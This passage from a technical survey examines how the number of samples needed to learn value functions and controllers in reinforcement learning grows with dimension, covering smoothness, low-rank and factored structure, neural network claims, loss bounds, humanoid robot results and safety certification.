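| Network with bounded total weight, average error only | about ε^(−2) | ε^(−4) | 4 |
| Linear in p known features | p log(1/ε) | ε^(−2) | 2 |

### Smoother Bellman updates

Stone's rate for functions with s bounded derivatives carries over to control if the Bellman update preserves smoothness. Maran and colleagues assume that updating a function with bounded derivatives up to order s produces another such function, with a bound that grows by at most a constant factor. Their algorithm then finds an ε-optimal policy with on the order of ε^(−(2+d/s)) simulator calls. No method has a smaller exponent, because even a one-step problem requires finding the maximum of a smooth function from noisy values.

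Earlier methods could not reach this exponent because of how they fitted polynomials. A trigonometric polynomial of degree N in d variables has on the order of N^d coefficients and can approximate the target to within about N^(−s). The standard error bound for a linear fit is that error times the square root of the number of coefficients, or about N^(d/2−s). This bound shrinks as N grows only if s exceeds d/2, so a problem with 23 coordinates would need s = 12.

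Maran and colleagues avoid the multiplication by moving each query a random distance from the intended point. The expected answer is a weighted average of the target over the surrounding region. With the right weights, this average is exactly a polynomial of degree N, and it is almost as close to the target as any such polynomial can be. The least-squares fit therefore has no approximation error to multiply. Some weights are negative, so the algorithm makes one query for the positive part and one for the negative part and subtracts.

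Deterministic systems generally fail the assumption when s is 2 or more. The assumption has to hold for every smooth function of state and action, including those with two equally good actions at some state. The maximum over actions has a kink at such a state, and without noise the Bellman update carries the kink into the next function.

Noise in the next state smooths the crease only over a width comparable to that of the noise. Suppose the slope jumps by 1 at the crease and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second derivative then reaches 40 and the third about 2,400. Ignoring constants, the entropy bound for s = 2 is (40/ε)^(d/2), compared with (1/ε)^d for the Lipschitz class. The bound for s = 2 is smaller only when ε is below 1/40, so this smoothness doesn't help at an accuracy of 0.1.

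The algorithm also requires a value for s, which is hard to verify from samples. A value that is too low wastes samples but preserves the guarantee, which no longer holds if the value is too high. For example, assuming s = 2 when the true value is 1 turns a target error of 0.01 into an error of order 0.1.

### Inputs on a low-dimensional set

A camera image with 4,500 pixel values may show a machine whose state has only four coordinates. The images then lie on a curved four-dimensional surface inside a 4,500-dimensional space. Covering this surface with balls of radius r takes on the order of r^(−4) balls, so the entropy of the Lipschitz functions on it grows as ε^(−4). A learner that averages within cells doesn't need to be given the surface's location, because it only has to fill the cells that contain data.

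Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization*, prove a bound of this kind for an actor-critic method with convolutional networks, a common type of network for images. They assume a finite set of actions, states that lie on a k-dimensional surface without sharp bends, and rewards and transition probabilities that are Hölder in the state with exponent α. The method then needs on the order of ε^(−(k/α+2)) samples to find a policy that is within ε of optimal on average over starting states. The bound grows only as a modest power of the number of pixels.

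The experiment uses CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole by moving left or right, with a maximum score of 200. Four numbers describe the cart and pole, but the learner sees images with 4,500, 18,000 or 40,500 values. With 8,192 samples per iteration, the best policy in each run scored about 200, 199 and 197 on average at the three resolutions. If the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of pixels, quadrupling the pixels would have raised it to the fourth power. The experiment rules that out, but it barely tests the exponent k/α + 2, because k is 4 at all three resolutions. Testing the exponent would take a series of machines with more and more moving parts.

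The theorem does not explain the scores either. Its bound contains the factor (1−γ)^(−(4k/α+10)), which is about 10^44 for k = 4, α = 1 and the experiment's γ of 0.98. The assumption on transition probabilities also excludes deterministic simulators. If two states lead with certainty to different next states, their next-state distributions do not overlap, however close the two states are. Xu and colleagues make this point about a state that rotates around a circle by a fixed angle, yet they list MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is normally deterministic, among the systems that satisfy the assumption.

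Wu and colleagues allow the states to form any set with a low Minkowski dimension, including sets that are not smooth surfaces, such as fractals. The Minkowski dimension is the number k for which the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the set grows as r^(−k) as r shrinks. The data may come from a single recorded trajectory if the influence of earlier states on later ones fades over time, and they only have to cover the states and actions reached by the learned policy and by policies close to the best one. However, the exponent in the bound contains a constant multiple of the Minkowski dimension, and reducing that constant increases the factor in front of the bound. Wu and colleagues also assume that Bellman updates of the critic stay in a fixed class of smooth functions.

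Wu and colleagues support the idea that real data have few dimensions by citing estimates for image collections such as MNIST and ImageNet. These collections contain handwritten digits and photographs, so the estimates give little information about the states of controlled machines. An engineer could measure the dimension k of her own data by dividing the space into a grid and counting the cells that contain at least one sample. Halving the cell width should multiply the count by 2^k. But a million samples occupy at most a million cells, so a count with cells of width 0.1 cannot indicate more than six dimensions.

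Low intrinsic dimension helps most when the input is redundant, as images are. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables whether the learner reads them from sensors or sees the arm through a camera. A walking robot traces a low-dimensional loop of states, but Xu and colleagues require starting states that cover the whole state space, including falls. Independent noise in every pixel raises the dimension, because the images fill the whole pixel space at scales finer than the noise.

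### Low-rank Q-functions

A Q-function has rank r if it is a sum of r products,

Q⋆(x,a) = f₁(x)g₁(a) + … + f_r(x)g_r(a).

Learning a Q-function of rank r means learning r functions of the state and r functions of the action, so the exponent depends on the larger of the state dimension d_S and the action dimension d_A rather than on their sum. Shah and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that needs on the order of ε^(−(max(d_S, d_A)+2)) simulator samples. For 17 state variables and 6 motors, the exponent falls from 25 to 19, which at ε = 0.1 reduces the number of samples by a factor of a million. The exponent still grows with the state dimension, which is the larger of the two in most robots.

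The algorithm treats values on a grid as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each action. For rank 1 it samples one column and one row, those of an anchor action a₀ and an anchor state x₀, and fills in the rest by

Q(x,a) = Q(x,a₀) Q(x₀,a) / Q(x₀,a₀).

For rank r it needs r anchor states and r anchor actions whose values differ enough to determine all the others.

Filling in the matrix enlarges errors. In the rank-1 case with positive rewards, it multiplies the largest error by up to 7R_max/R_min, where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. Each round of value iteration shrinks errors only by a factor of γ, so the proof needs γ to be small enough to offset this growth. Even if all rewards are nearly equal, Shah and colleagues' theorem requires γ below 1/14. Their refinements raise this limit to 1/3 at most, which is an effective horizon of one and a half steps.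 The theorem therefore does not cover a pendulum with γ = 0.99. However, Shah and colleagues report that several standard control tasks have Q-functions of nearly low rank, and that their method needed significantly fewer samples on these tasks than a method that ignores the rank.

Rank depends on how precisely the best action has to match the state. If x and a are single numbers and Q = −(x−a)², expanding the square gives −x² + 2xa − a², which has rank 3. If Q is nearly zero except on a narrow ridge of width w along the line a = x, its rank is about 1/w. The singular values of a matrix of Q computed on a coarse grid show how many products matter, but the grid can miss a narrow ridge.

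### Factored dynamics

Sometimes the structure is in the dynamics. In a factored decision process, each part of the next state depends on only a few of the current state and action coordinates. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a power system, where demand varies randomly but does not depend on how much power the operator generates. Robots that work far apart are another example, because one robot's actions hardly affect the others.

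Suppose ten state coordinates and one action coordinate each take ten values, which makes 10^11 state-action pairs. If each next coordinate depends on only three of the eleven, it has 1,000 possible input combinations, so a learner can estimate ten tables with 1,000 rows each. Earlier methods for factored processes need samples in proportion to the sum of the table sizes, here 10,000. In favourable cases, Lu and colleagues reduce this to the size of the largest table, 1,000, by using each simulator call to update several tables at once. The required number of samples still contains the factor 1/(ε²(1−γ)³). Their method also works when the dynamics factor only approximately, but the final policy is then further from optimal.

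Lu and colleagues study finite sets of states. If the tables came from dividing continuous coordinates into cells of width proportional to ε, and each next coordinate depended on k others, the same reasoning would suggest an exponent of about k + 2.

Factored dynamics do not make V⋆ a sum of simple functions. If each coordinate's next value depends on three others, its value after two steps depends on up to nine, and after a few more steps on all of them. Value iteration on the learned tables still has to sweep over all 10^10 states. As with the queueing networks, this computation can be unavoidable. Factored dynamics therefore reduce only the number of samples needed, which matters more when data come from hardware than when they come from a fast simulator.

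The equations of motion usually show whether a system factors. Linked pendulums do not factor. A torque at one joint pushes on every link, so each link's acceleration depends on the angles and velocities of all the links.

### Sums and compositions

Ten separate pendulums, each with its own motor and reward, have 20 state coordinates in total, but their joint value function V⋆ is a sum of ten functions of two coordinates each. The entropy of such sums grows as ε^(−2). If the motors share a limited power supply, V⋆ is no longer such a sum, because power used by one pendulum leaves less for the others, and the best action for each motor then depends on all 20 coordinates.

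Composition is a more general structure, in which a function is built in layers and each component takes only a few inputs. Wu and colleagues extend their offline bound to policies and value functions of this kind. If every component is Lipschitz and has at most k inputs, the number of samples grows as ε^(−(k+2)), whatever the total number of coordinates. If the components are only Hölder, their exponents multiply from layer to layer, so three layers with exponent ½ give a function with exponent 1/8.

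In a deterministic system, the value function V^π of a fixed policy is naturally layered, because the state after t steps is the result of applying the dynamics t times and V^π sums the discounted rewards along the way. If, under that policy, each coordinate of the next state depends on only a few coordinates of the current state, V^π is a composition of simple functions with one layer per time step. But the Lipschitz constants of the layers multiply, so in a system that stretches distances, the small exponent comes with a very large constant.

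An engineer with a simulator can test whether V splits into a sum over two groups of coordinates u and v. She picks two settings of each group and checks that

V(u,v) − V(u′,v) − V(u,v′) + V(u′,v′) = 0.

A large result disproves the split. Small results at many random points make it plausible, but the points can miss an interaction confined to a small region, such as a collision between two arms.

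### Three claims about neural networks

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that neural network approximation "breaks the curse of dimensionality" in dynamic programming. They choose a set of states and adjust a network's weights until it nearly satisfies the Bellman equation at those states, using random draws of the next state to estimate expectations.

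The statement combines three claims that need separate support: that a network with few weights can closely approximate V, that a moderate number of samples is enough to determine those weights, and that training finds them.

**Few weights.** The claim that a network needs few weights is false for the whole Lipschitz class, since approximating every function in the class takes at least (L/2ε)^d bits of weights. Rawat and Rust limit the claim to certain classes of sufficiently smooth functions and credit Barron (1993) with the first result of this kind. To see why such a result holds, suppose V is C times a weighted average of simple units, possibly infinitely many, each with outputs between −1 and 1. If we draw m units at random according to their weights and multiply their plain average by C, the result at any state x has mean V(x) and variance at most C²/m. Some choice of m units therefore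 has a mean-square error of at most C²/m. With C = 10, 10,000 units are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in any number of dimensions.

C can still depend on the dimension. Barron's version writes V as a combination of waves and bounds C by the sum of each wave's size times its frequency. For a single bell-shaped bump in 23 dimensions, this sum is about eight times the bump's steepest slope, whether the bump is wide or narrow. For many bumps with random signs, the sum grows roughly as the square root of their number, so a million bumps make it about a thousand times larger. Barron's condition therefore allows a function with a few narrow bumps but excludes most of the functions in the Fano argument, which have bumps everywhere.

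If C is moderate, the bounds on Rademacher complexity described earlier imply that on the order of C²/ε⁴ samples are enough for an average error of ε in any dimension. For C = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million samples. This bound covers only average error, but the class still contains single narrow bumps, and finding one that could make a greedy policy choose a bad action takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

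The minimax rate for the full Lipschitz class still applies to neural networks. When a network learns an accurate critic from far fewer samples than this rate requires, the true value function probably belongs to a much smaller class that suits the network, so the result is evidence about the task as well as the network.

A function can also nearly satisfy the Bellman equation and still be far from V. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant c to the true V leaves a residual of only (1−γ)c, which is 0.1 for an error of 10 at γ = 0.99. They add that a constant shift doesn't affect the choice of actions. A shift in only one part of the state space can affect it, yet the average residual stays small if the system seldom crosses the border of that part.

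**Successful training.** Rawat and Rust concede that finding the best weights may also suffer from the curse. They cite a 1976 result of Yudin and Nemirovski that random search does not remove the curse from general non-convex minimization. Xu and colleagues assume that every training problem in their method is solvable, even with an added limit on how steep the network may be, but note that little theory supports this for gradient descent. Convergence proofs exist for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, but according to Xu and colleagues, these guarantees contain constants that can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Networks often train well in practice, as in the CartPole experiment, so what is missing is mostly a theoretical explanation.

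### A linear critic that needs exponentially many samples

Learning from transitions can require many samples even when the function class is small. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove this for offline policy evaluation, in which a learner estimates the value of a fixed policy from recorded transitions and cannot collect more. They assume that Q is linear in p known features, so p weights represent it exactly and can be fitted with linear algebra. Yet whenever pγ² exceeds 1, which at γ = 0.99 means two or more features, some problems require a number of samples that grows exponentially with p.

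A version of their construction with 60 features has 20 levels:

1. Each level has three ordinary states, and each ordinary state has a feature of its own.
2. Each level also has one special state. Its feature vector is the sum of the three ordinary ones divided by √3, which keeps its length at 1. The three ordinary states have equal values, so by linearity the special state is worth √3 times as much as each of them.
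3. An ordinary state above the bottom level earns nothing and leads to the special state one level down.
4. An ordinary state at the bottom stays where it is and earns +1 or −1 at random, with a mean that is either zero or very slightly positive.

The recordings contain all the ordinary states equally often but never start from a special state. The learner has to estimate the value of the top special state. The value of the ordinary states is multiplied by √3γ, or 1.71, with each level up, and the top special state is worth about 49,000 times as much as an ordinary state at the bottom.

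To decide whether the top value is 0 or 1, the learner has to decide whether the mean reward at the bottom is 0 or 0.0000002. With rewards of +1 and −1, this takes on the order of 10^13 samples. With 30 features and 10 levels, it would take about 5 × 10^8 samples.

The difficulty in this example comes from a small error that grows at every step back from the reward, much as the error grew from round to round in the two-state example of divergence. The example involves neither a hidden bump nor covering numbers.

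The recordings cover the features as evenly as possible, since every feature appears equally often, but they lack the particular combination of features that the next states have. Chen and colleagues state the missing condition. In every direction of feature space, the mean square of the features over the next states must be less than 1/γ² times the mean square over the recorded states. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 1.02, and in the example the ratio reaches at least 3. If this condition holds, the starting state is well covered, and the weights are of moderate size, repeated least squares needs on the order of p²/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithms. Without the mean-square condition, even infinite data can be insufficient. For example, if all the recordings come from states that earn nothing and lead to the ordinary states, they can cover every feature while containing no information about the reward.

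The condition on the ratio holds for data from the policy under evaluation once that policy has run for long enough, because states and their successors then have the same distribution and the ratio is 1. The condition may fail when an engineer evaluates a new policy with data from an old one.

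## What the bounds mean for controllers

Engineers learn value functions in order to build controllers, and a controller can be good even if its critic is inaccurate. The argument that controllers of high-dimensional systems are hard to learn usually runs as follows:

1. All we know about V⋆ is that it is Lipschitz.
2. With only that knowledge, learning V⋆ to within ε everywhere takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.
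3. A controller that acts greedily on a critic with error ε can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ).
4. Learning a good controller therefore takes exponentially many samples.

Although the bounds on samples and on lost reward are both theorems, the conclusion does not follow from them, because an accurate critic is enough for a good controller but may not be necessary.

### From value error to lost reward

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, start from the state where the greedy controller loses the most. Suppose it chooses action b there although a is optimal. Judged by the critic, b looked at least as good as a. The critic misjudges each next state by at most ε, so b is really worse than a by at most 2γε. From the next state on, the controller loses at most the same maximum again, discounted:

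maximum loss ≤ 2γε + γ × maximum loss.

Solving this gives 2γε/(1−γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99. For a critic that estimates Q, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε.

An engineer who doesn't know V⋆ can't compute ε, but she can bound it by computing how much one Bellman update changes her critic. If the change is at most δ at every state, ε is at most δ/(1−γ) and the loss is at most 2γδ/(1−γ)², which is 19,800δ at γ = 0.99.

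The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) suggest that the bound on the loss is probably loose, and in most systems it is, but some systems attain it. Suppose a controller in state A can stay there at a penalty of 0.198 per step, or move without penalty to state B, where nothing further happens. Both states have an optimal value of 0. If a critic assigns values of 0.1 to A and −0.1 to B, the two actions look equally good. A controller that always breaks the tie by staying incurs a total discounted penalty of 19.8, which is 198 times the critic's error.

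For three linked pendulums, with six state coordinates, values from 0 to 100 and L = 100, an engineer might accept a loss of 10 points. To guarantee this through the critic, she needs a critic accurate to within ε = 0.05. By the formula (L/2ε)^d, that takes 9 × 10^17 exact samples, which would take 30,000 years to collect at a million per second. If the samples have noise of standard deviation 50, cell averaging needs about 6 × 10^25 of them for the same accuracy. Learning V⋆ itself to within 10 points takes only 15,625 exact samples.

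Singh and Yee point out that even a small loss does not guarantee success at the task. If a controller earned reward only while a pendulum was upright, getting it upright after 500 steps would be worth less than one point out of 100, so a controller that never did so would lose less than a point.

### A direct argument about controllers

The exponent also applies to controllers, by an argument that does not involve a critic. Divide the state space into cells and give the controller two actions. In each cell, one action earns ½ plus a hat of height ε, the other earns ½ minus the same hat, and a coin toss decides which is which. The next state is uniformly random whatever the controller does. In a cell without samples, a learner can only guess, and a wrong guess at the centre loses at least 2ε. If the rewards have Lipschitz constant L, there is room for (L/2ε)^d cells, so a learner needs at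 least that many exact samples to guarantee a loss below 2ε at every state. (For exact density queries, Chow and Tsitsiklis had to withdraw their proof of a similar claim about policies.)

The numbers in this example are much milder than those for the three linked pendulums. With six coordinates (d = 6), L = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 15,625 cells. A learner that takes no samples and guesses everywhere loses an average of 0.1/7 per step, because the average height of a hat is 1/(d+1) of its peak. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, this totals 1.4 points out of 100. Worst-case guarantees for controllers require exponentially many samples, but a controller that fails to meet one can still lose little on average.

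### Ranking actions

A controller's loss is the sum of what its individual choices give up:

V⋆(x₀) − V^π(x₀) = E Σ γ^t [V⋆(x_t) − Q⋆(x_t, π(x_t))],

where x₀, x₁, … are the states that the controller itself visits. A term is zero whenever the controller picks the best action. If it acts greedily on a Q-critic with error ε, no term exceeds 2ε, which again gives the bound of 2ε/(1−γ).

The action gap at a state is the difference in Q⋆ between the best action and the second best. A Q-critic ranks the best action first if its error is less than half the gap. If the gap is 1 at every state, a critic with an error of at most 0.4 yields a perfect controller, although the general bound allows a loss of 80.

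A gap at every state is usually impossible, though. If Q⋆ is continuous and the best action is left in one region and right in another, the two actions tie somewhere in between. Near a tie, choosing the wrong action loses little value. If the controller spends 1% of its discounted time in states with a gap below 2ε, it loses at most 2ε in total rather than 200ε.

Frequent decisions shrink the gaps in value between actions. A pendulum's controller can correct a wrong torque a twentieth of a second later, so the gap may be a small fraction of a point while the values go up to 100. A critic can therefore be accurate to within 1% of that range and still rank torques wrongly.

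Adding a constant to a V-critic changes none of the controller's choices, so the harm from the critic's error depends on how much the error differs between the next states the controller can choose from. Suppose the pendulum's motor is just strong enough to hold the arm at 30 degrees from upright. Full torque to the left and full torque to the right then lead to states about 0.03 apart on the unit square. If the critic's error has a slope of at most 1, the controller loses at most about 3 points, however large the error is. But keeping that slope small requires learning the value function's slopes accurately, which by Stone's exponents takes more data than learning its values.

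### Accuracy where the controller goes

The sum of losses includes only states that the controller visits, so large errors in the critic's values elsewhere do not add to it. The exception is a region where the critic's values are too high, because a greedy controller will steer towards it. A robot that walks undisturbed needs accurate values only near the loop of states it traces with each stride.

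Disturbances widen the region of states where the value function must be accurate. In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to imitate recorded human motions. Their method simulates 32 steps ahead and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after that. They report that training without the critic can achieve a similar score when the motion is undisturbed. The critic matters after a push, when the reward for recovering may come more than 32 steps later.

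### Linear-quadratic control

Some value functions are easy to learn in any dimension. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is Ax + Ba for fixed matrices A and B, and each step has a cost that is quadratic in the state x and the action a. Suppose the current guess for the cost-to-go is xᵀPx. Minimizing over the action gives a = −Kx for some matrix K, and substituting this back gives another quadratic function of x, so value iteration only has to update the matrix P.

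With 100 state variables, the symmetric matrix P has 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 independent entries, so 5,050 well-chosen exact values determine the function everywhere. A grid with two points per axis would have about 10^30 points. If the values are noisy, least squares needs about 505,000 samples to reduce the root-mean-square error to a tenth of the noise. The controller is simpler still, since with ten motors K has 1,000 entries.

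When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the value function is Lipschitz on a bounded domain, so it belongs to the class with the exponential lower bound. But knowing that the dynamics and costs have this form rules out hidden bumps.

Few machines are linear over their whole range. A pendulum is nearly linear close to upright, so a quadratic value function works for balancing it but not for swinging it up. Even when a machine is linear, hard limits on its motors split the value function into quadratic pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of limits.

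### Controllers without a global critic

Model predictive control, as Rawat describes it, repeatedly solves a finite-horizon problem with an explicit model. The controller optimizes the next N actions from its current state, applies the first, and starts again from the next state. For an arm with seven motors and 30 steps, it adjusts 210 numbers. It never needs values over the whole state space. However, the optimizer may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, such as carrying a load around the longer side of an obstacle.

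Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return, which they estimate from trial runs. The most common one in robotics, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is an actor-critic method. When PPO compares the critic's predictions with complete returns, an inaccurate critic makes the updates noisier but does not bias them, because its prediction at a state does not depend on the action taken. In practice, PPO replaces the later part of the return with the critic's estimate, which introduces some bias.

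The lower bound with two actions per cell applies to any learner, so these methods cannot guarantee a near-optimal controller from few samples either. They keep the number of samples manageable by searching only for a local optimum.

Imitation learning avoids values altogether, but a worst-case guarantee brings covering numbers back. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, fit a policy with Lipschitz constant at most α to the actions of an expert whose policy has constant α⋆. If every state lies within δ of a demonstrated one, the learned action differs from the expert's by at most

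(α + α⋆)δ + the training error.

For small errors, the bound on the extra control cost is roughly proportional to this difference. The proof assumes that the expert stabilizes the system and that the error is small enough to keep the trajectories inside the region of interest.

The test used a simulated vehicle with four state variables, starting within distance 2 of the target. The expert was a linear-quadratic controller with α⋆ = 0.51, and one learned policy had the limit α = 1. To guarantee an action error of at most 0.1 with no training error, δ must be 0.066. Comparing volumes shows that covering the region then takes at least 830,000 demonstrated states, or 6 × 10^17 with 12 state variables. In the test, the learned policy matched the expert exactly. If the expert is known to be linear, its eight coefficients can be computed from four independent states.

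### Evidence from humanoid robots

Since 2025, several groups have trained humanoid controllers in simulation and then run them on real robots. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) solved a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and transferred a policy to a full-size robot. The method is off-policy, meaning it reuses data from earlier policies to train a Q-critic. Later that year, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, also by Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, trained two robots to walk using all their joints, on rough ground and under repeated pushes. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports a robot that walks backwards and one that squats, picks up a load and carries it.

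*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,024 simulators in parallel and kept up to ten million transitions to train the critic. Across more than 60 tasks, it performed about as well as PPO on systems with few dimensions and much better on those with many.

*QTOP* (Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman, 2026) trains a robot with 29 joints to follow recorded human motions. Its critic has 154 inputs, so a grid with two cells per axis would have 2 × 10^46 cells. The table shows how far actual training falls short of covering such a grid, under the generous assumption that each GPU simulates a million transitions per second. The last row is SONIC, an earlier motion tracker that Liao and colleagues used for comparison.

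| Training run | Computing time | Transitions, at most | Coordinates that a two-cell grid could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, Seo and colleagues | 15 minutes on one GPU | 9 × 10^8 | 29 |
| Motion tracking, Liao and colleagues | 3 hours on one GPU | 10^10 | 33 |
| Motion tracking, Peschl and colleagues | 1,303 GPU-hours | 5 × 10^12 | 42 |
| Motion tracking, SONIC | about 21,000 GPU-hours | 8 × 10^13 | 46 |

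These successes are consistent with the bounds, which concern the largest error at any state for the hardest function in the Lipschitz class. The experiments instead measure reward or tracking error along trajectories. The optimal return for walking is unknown, so we cannot tell how far these controllers fall short of it. The results also do not show that the critics are accurate, since a critic with large errors can still rank actions well enough for the controller to succeed.

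The results do suggest that the tasks are much easier than the worst case, for several reasons:

- **Frequent reward.** Motion tracking scores the robot at every step, and Liao and colleagues credit this for how little their results varied between training runs. For walking, Seo and colleagues found that γ = 0.97 helped. At that setting the effective horizon is 33 steps and Singh and Yee's factor falls from 198 to 65.
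- **Built-in feedback.** The policies usually output target positions for the joints, and a simple feedback loop at each joint drives it there. The system that the learner has to control is therefore tamer than the bare machine.
- **Shared physics.** Liao and colleagues trained one model of the robot's dynamics for all motions. Its prediction error stayed stable as the recordings grew from 1 hour to 264.
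- **Redundant inputs.** Of the 154 inputs in *QTOP*, 29 repeat the previous action and 58 describe the pose and joint velocities to imitate. The latter come from 24 hours of recordings, about 4.3 million frames strung along curves.

Peschl and colleagues also found that the average position error in tracking fell from 5.5 to 3.5 centimetres as the computing time for training grew 95-fold. At the Lipschitz rate of n^(−1/156), 95 times as many samples would reduce an error by only 3%. The comparison is rough because tracking error is not critic error, but the difference is large.

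Critics still seem to be the weak point. When Peschl and colleagues computed training updates separately for each motion, the critic's updates conflicted more than the policy's. In their tests, two off-policy methods tracked unseen motions worse than PPO, with errors of 55 and 69 millimetres compared with PPO's 46. These methods adjust the policy by following the critic's gradient, so they depend on the critic more than PPO does. However, Seo and colleagues found that similar methods matched or outperformed PPO at motion tracking. They trained on individual motions, such as a dance, which may explain the difference, because a critic for a large library of motions has much more to learn.

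### Guarantees at every state

A factory that puts a robot next to people may want proof that the robot will stay safe when it starts from any state in some region. Good average performance does not prove this, and neither does a critic that is accurate only near the usual trajectories.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes safe sets on a grid, is practical only up to about six state variables. The drone race studied by Li and colleagues has 12, so a grid with 20 points per axis would need 4 × 10^15 values, or 16 petabytes.

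Li and colleagues check small regions instead. They simulate the learned controller from one state without disturbances, and then ask how far the drone could stray if it started up to ρ away and applied the same actions. If one step stretches distances by at most L_f and a disturbance adds at most b, the deviation after t steps is at most

L_f^t ρ + b(1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1)).

If the simulated trajectory clears every obstacle and enters the target by a wide enough margin, every starting state within a distance ρ of the simulated one is safe. The computation needed to check this grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, and the check can run ten times per second during flight. In 50 flights from certified starting states, the drone always overtook its rival, excluding a few crashes caused by weak batteries or failed position sensors.

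Certifying a whole region in advance requires covering it with such balls and checking each one. With ρ = 0.05, covering the 12-dimensional unit cube takes at least 10^12 checks, or about 3,000 years at ten checks per second. Unstable systems need even smaller balls because small deviations grow. Deviations of the upright pendulum grow by a factor of 1.17 per step, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches 0.11 in 30 steps.

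### Learned certificates

A Lyapunov function W is positive everywhere except at the target state and decreases along every trajectory. If its rate of change never exceeds −cW, then W shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). A barrier function similarly marks a set of states that the controlled system never leaves. A network can learn any function that satisfies the conditions and does not have to approximate a particular one such as V⋆. But the conditions have to hold at every state, and the number of samples needed to check them again depends on covering numbers.

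In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) train a network to produce W for robot arms. Torque enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition on W is a single linear inequality in the torque. A filter replaces any torque that violates this inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it. On a simulated arm with two joints, the method reduced tracking error by 41% with ordinary friction, and most of the gain came from the learned W.

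To certify the whole operating region, they draw N states uniformly and bound the largest violation of the condition, with probability 1 − η, by the violation in the sample plus

C (ln(1/η)/N)^(1/(d+2)).

The two-joint arm has d = 10, because the state includes tracking errors as well as angles and velocities. Cirrincione and Fagiolini write that 10,000 to 100,000 samples give a non-vacuous bound, but their own constants do not support this. At N = 100,000 and η = 0.05, C is multiplied by 0.42. C contains the term B D^(d/(d+2)), where B is the largest possible violation at a single state and D is the diameter of the region. They use a region of radius 3 elsewhere in the paper. With D = 6, this term alone adds 1.9B to the bound, and any bound above B is vacuous. The term's contribution falls below B only after about 180 million samples. For an arm with seven joints, d is 35 by the same count,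 and halving the added term takes 2^37, or about 10^11, times as many samples.

The proof also uses the average violation in the sample, which can be almost zero even when the condition fails badly in one small region. Using the largest violation instead repairs the statement. A computer can evaluate the condition at a given state without noise, so the added term then shrinks as N^(−1/d), up to logarithms. But in ten dimensions, 100,000 samples amount to only about three per axis.

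Structure can remove the need to sample. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) limit how strongly each output of the policy may react to each input, then solve a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices whose size grows only polynomially with the number of variables. If the program has a solution, every policy within the limits keeps the system stable, in the sense that bounded disturbance energy produces bounded output energy. The method requires the linear part of the dynamics to be stable by itself, so an upright pendulum qualifies only if a simpler controller already balances it. Stability also does not guarantee good performance on the task.

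### Most states instead of every state

If a guarantee may leave out a small fraction of starting states, the number of tests it needs does not depend on the dimension. A tester can draw N starting states at random and run the controller from each. A controller that fails with probability p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once N exceeds about 3/p. So 3,000 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the controller succeeds from at least 99.9% of starting states. The calculation does not require a Lipschitz constant and is the same for a pendulum and a humanoid.

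If the 50 drone flights were random draws, they would imply a failure rate below 6%. Liao and colleagues' controller failed on 25 of 129,514 motions after three hours of training, and on none after 9.8 hours on two GPUs. Zero failures would imply a rate below 0.0023% if the motions were a random sample of what the robot will meet in use, but benchmark motions are not.

In high dimensions, a region can span much of every coordinate's range and still take up little of the volume. In the 12-dimensional unit cube, a cube with sides of 0.56 takes up only 0.1% of the volume. A controller could fail everywhere in that smaller cube and still meet a 99.9% guarantee.

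The guarantee also depends on the distribution of starting states. If a new job makes some starting states up to c times as likely as in the tests, the bound on the failure rate is multiplied by c. Confining each of 12 coordinates to half its former range gives c = 2^12 = 4,096, which makes a bound of 0.1% useless by raising it above 100%.
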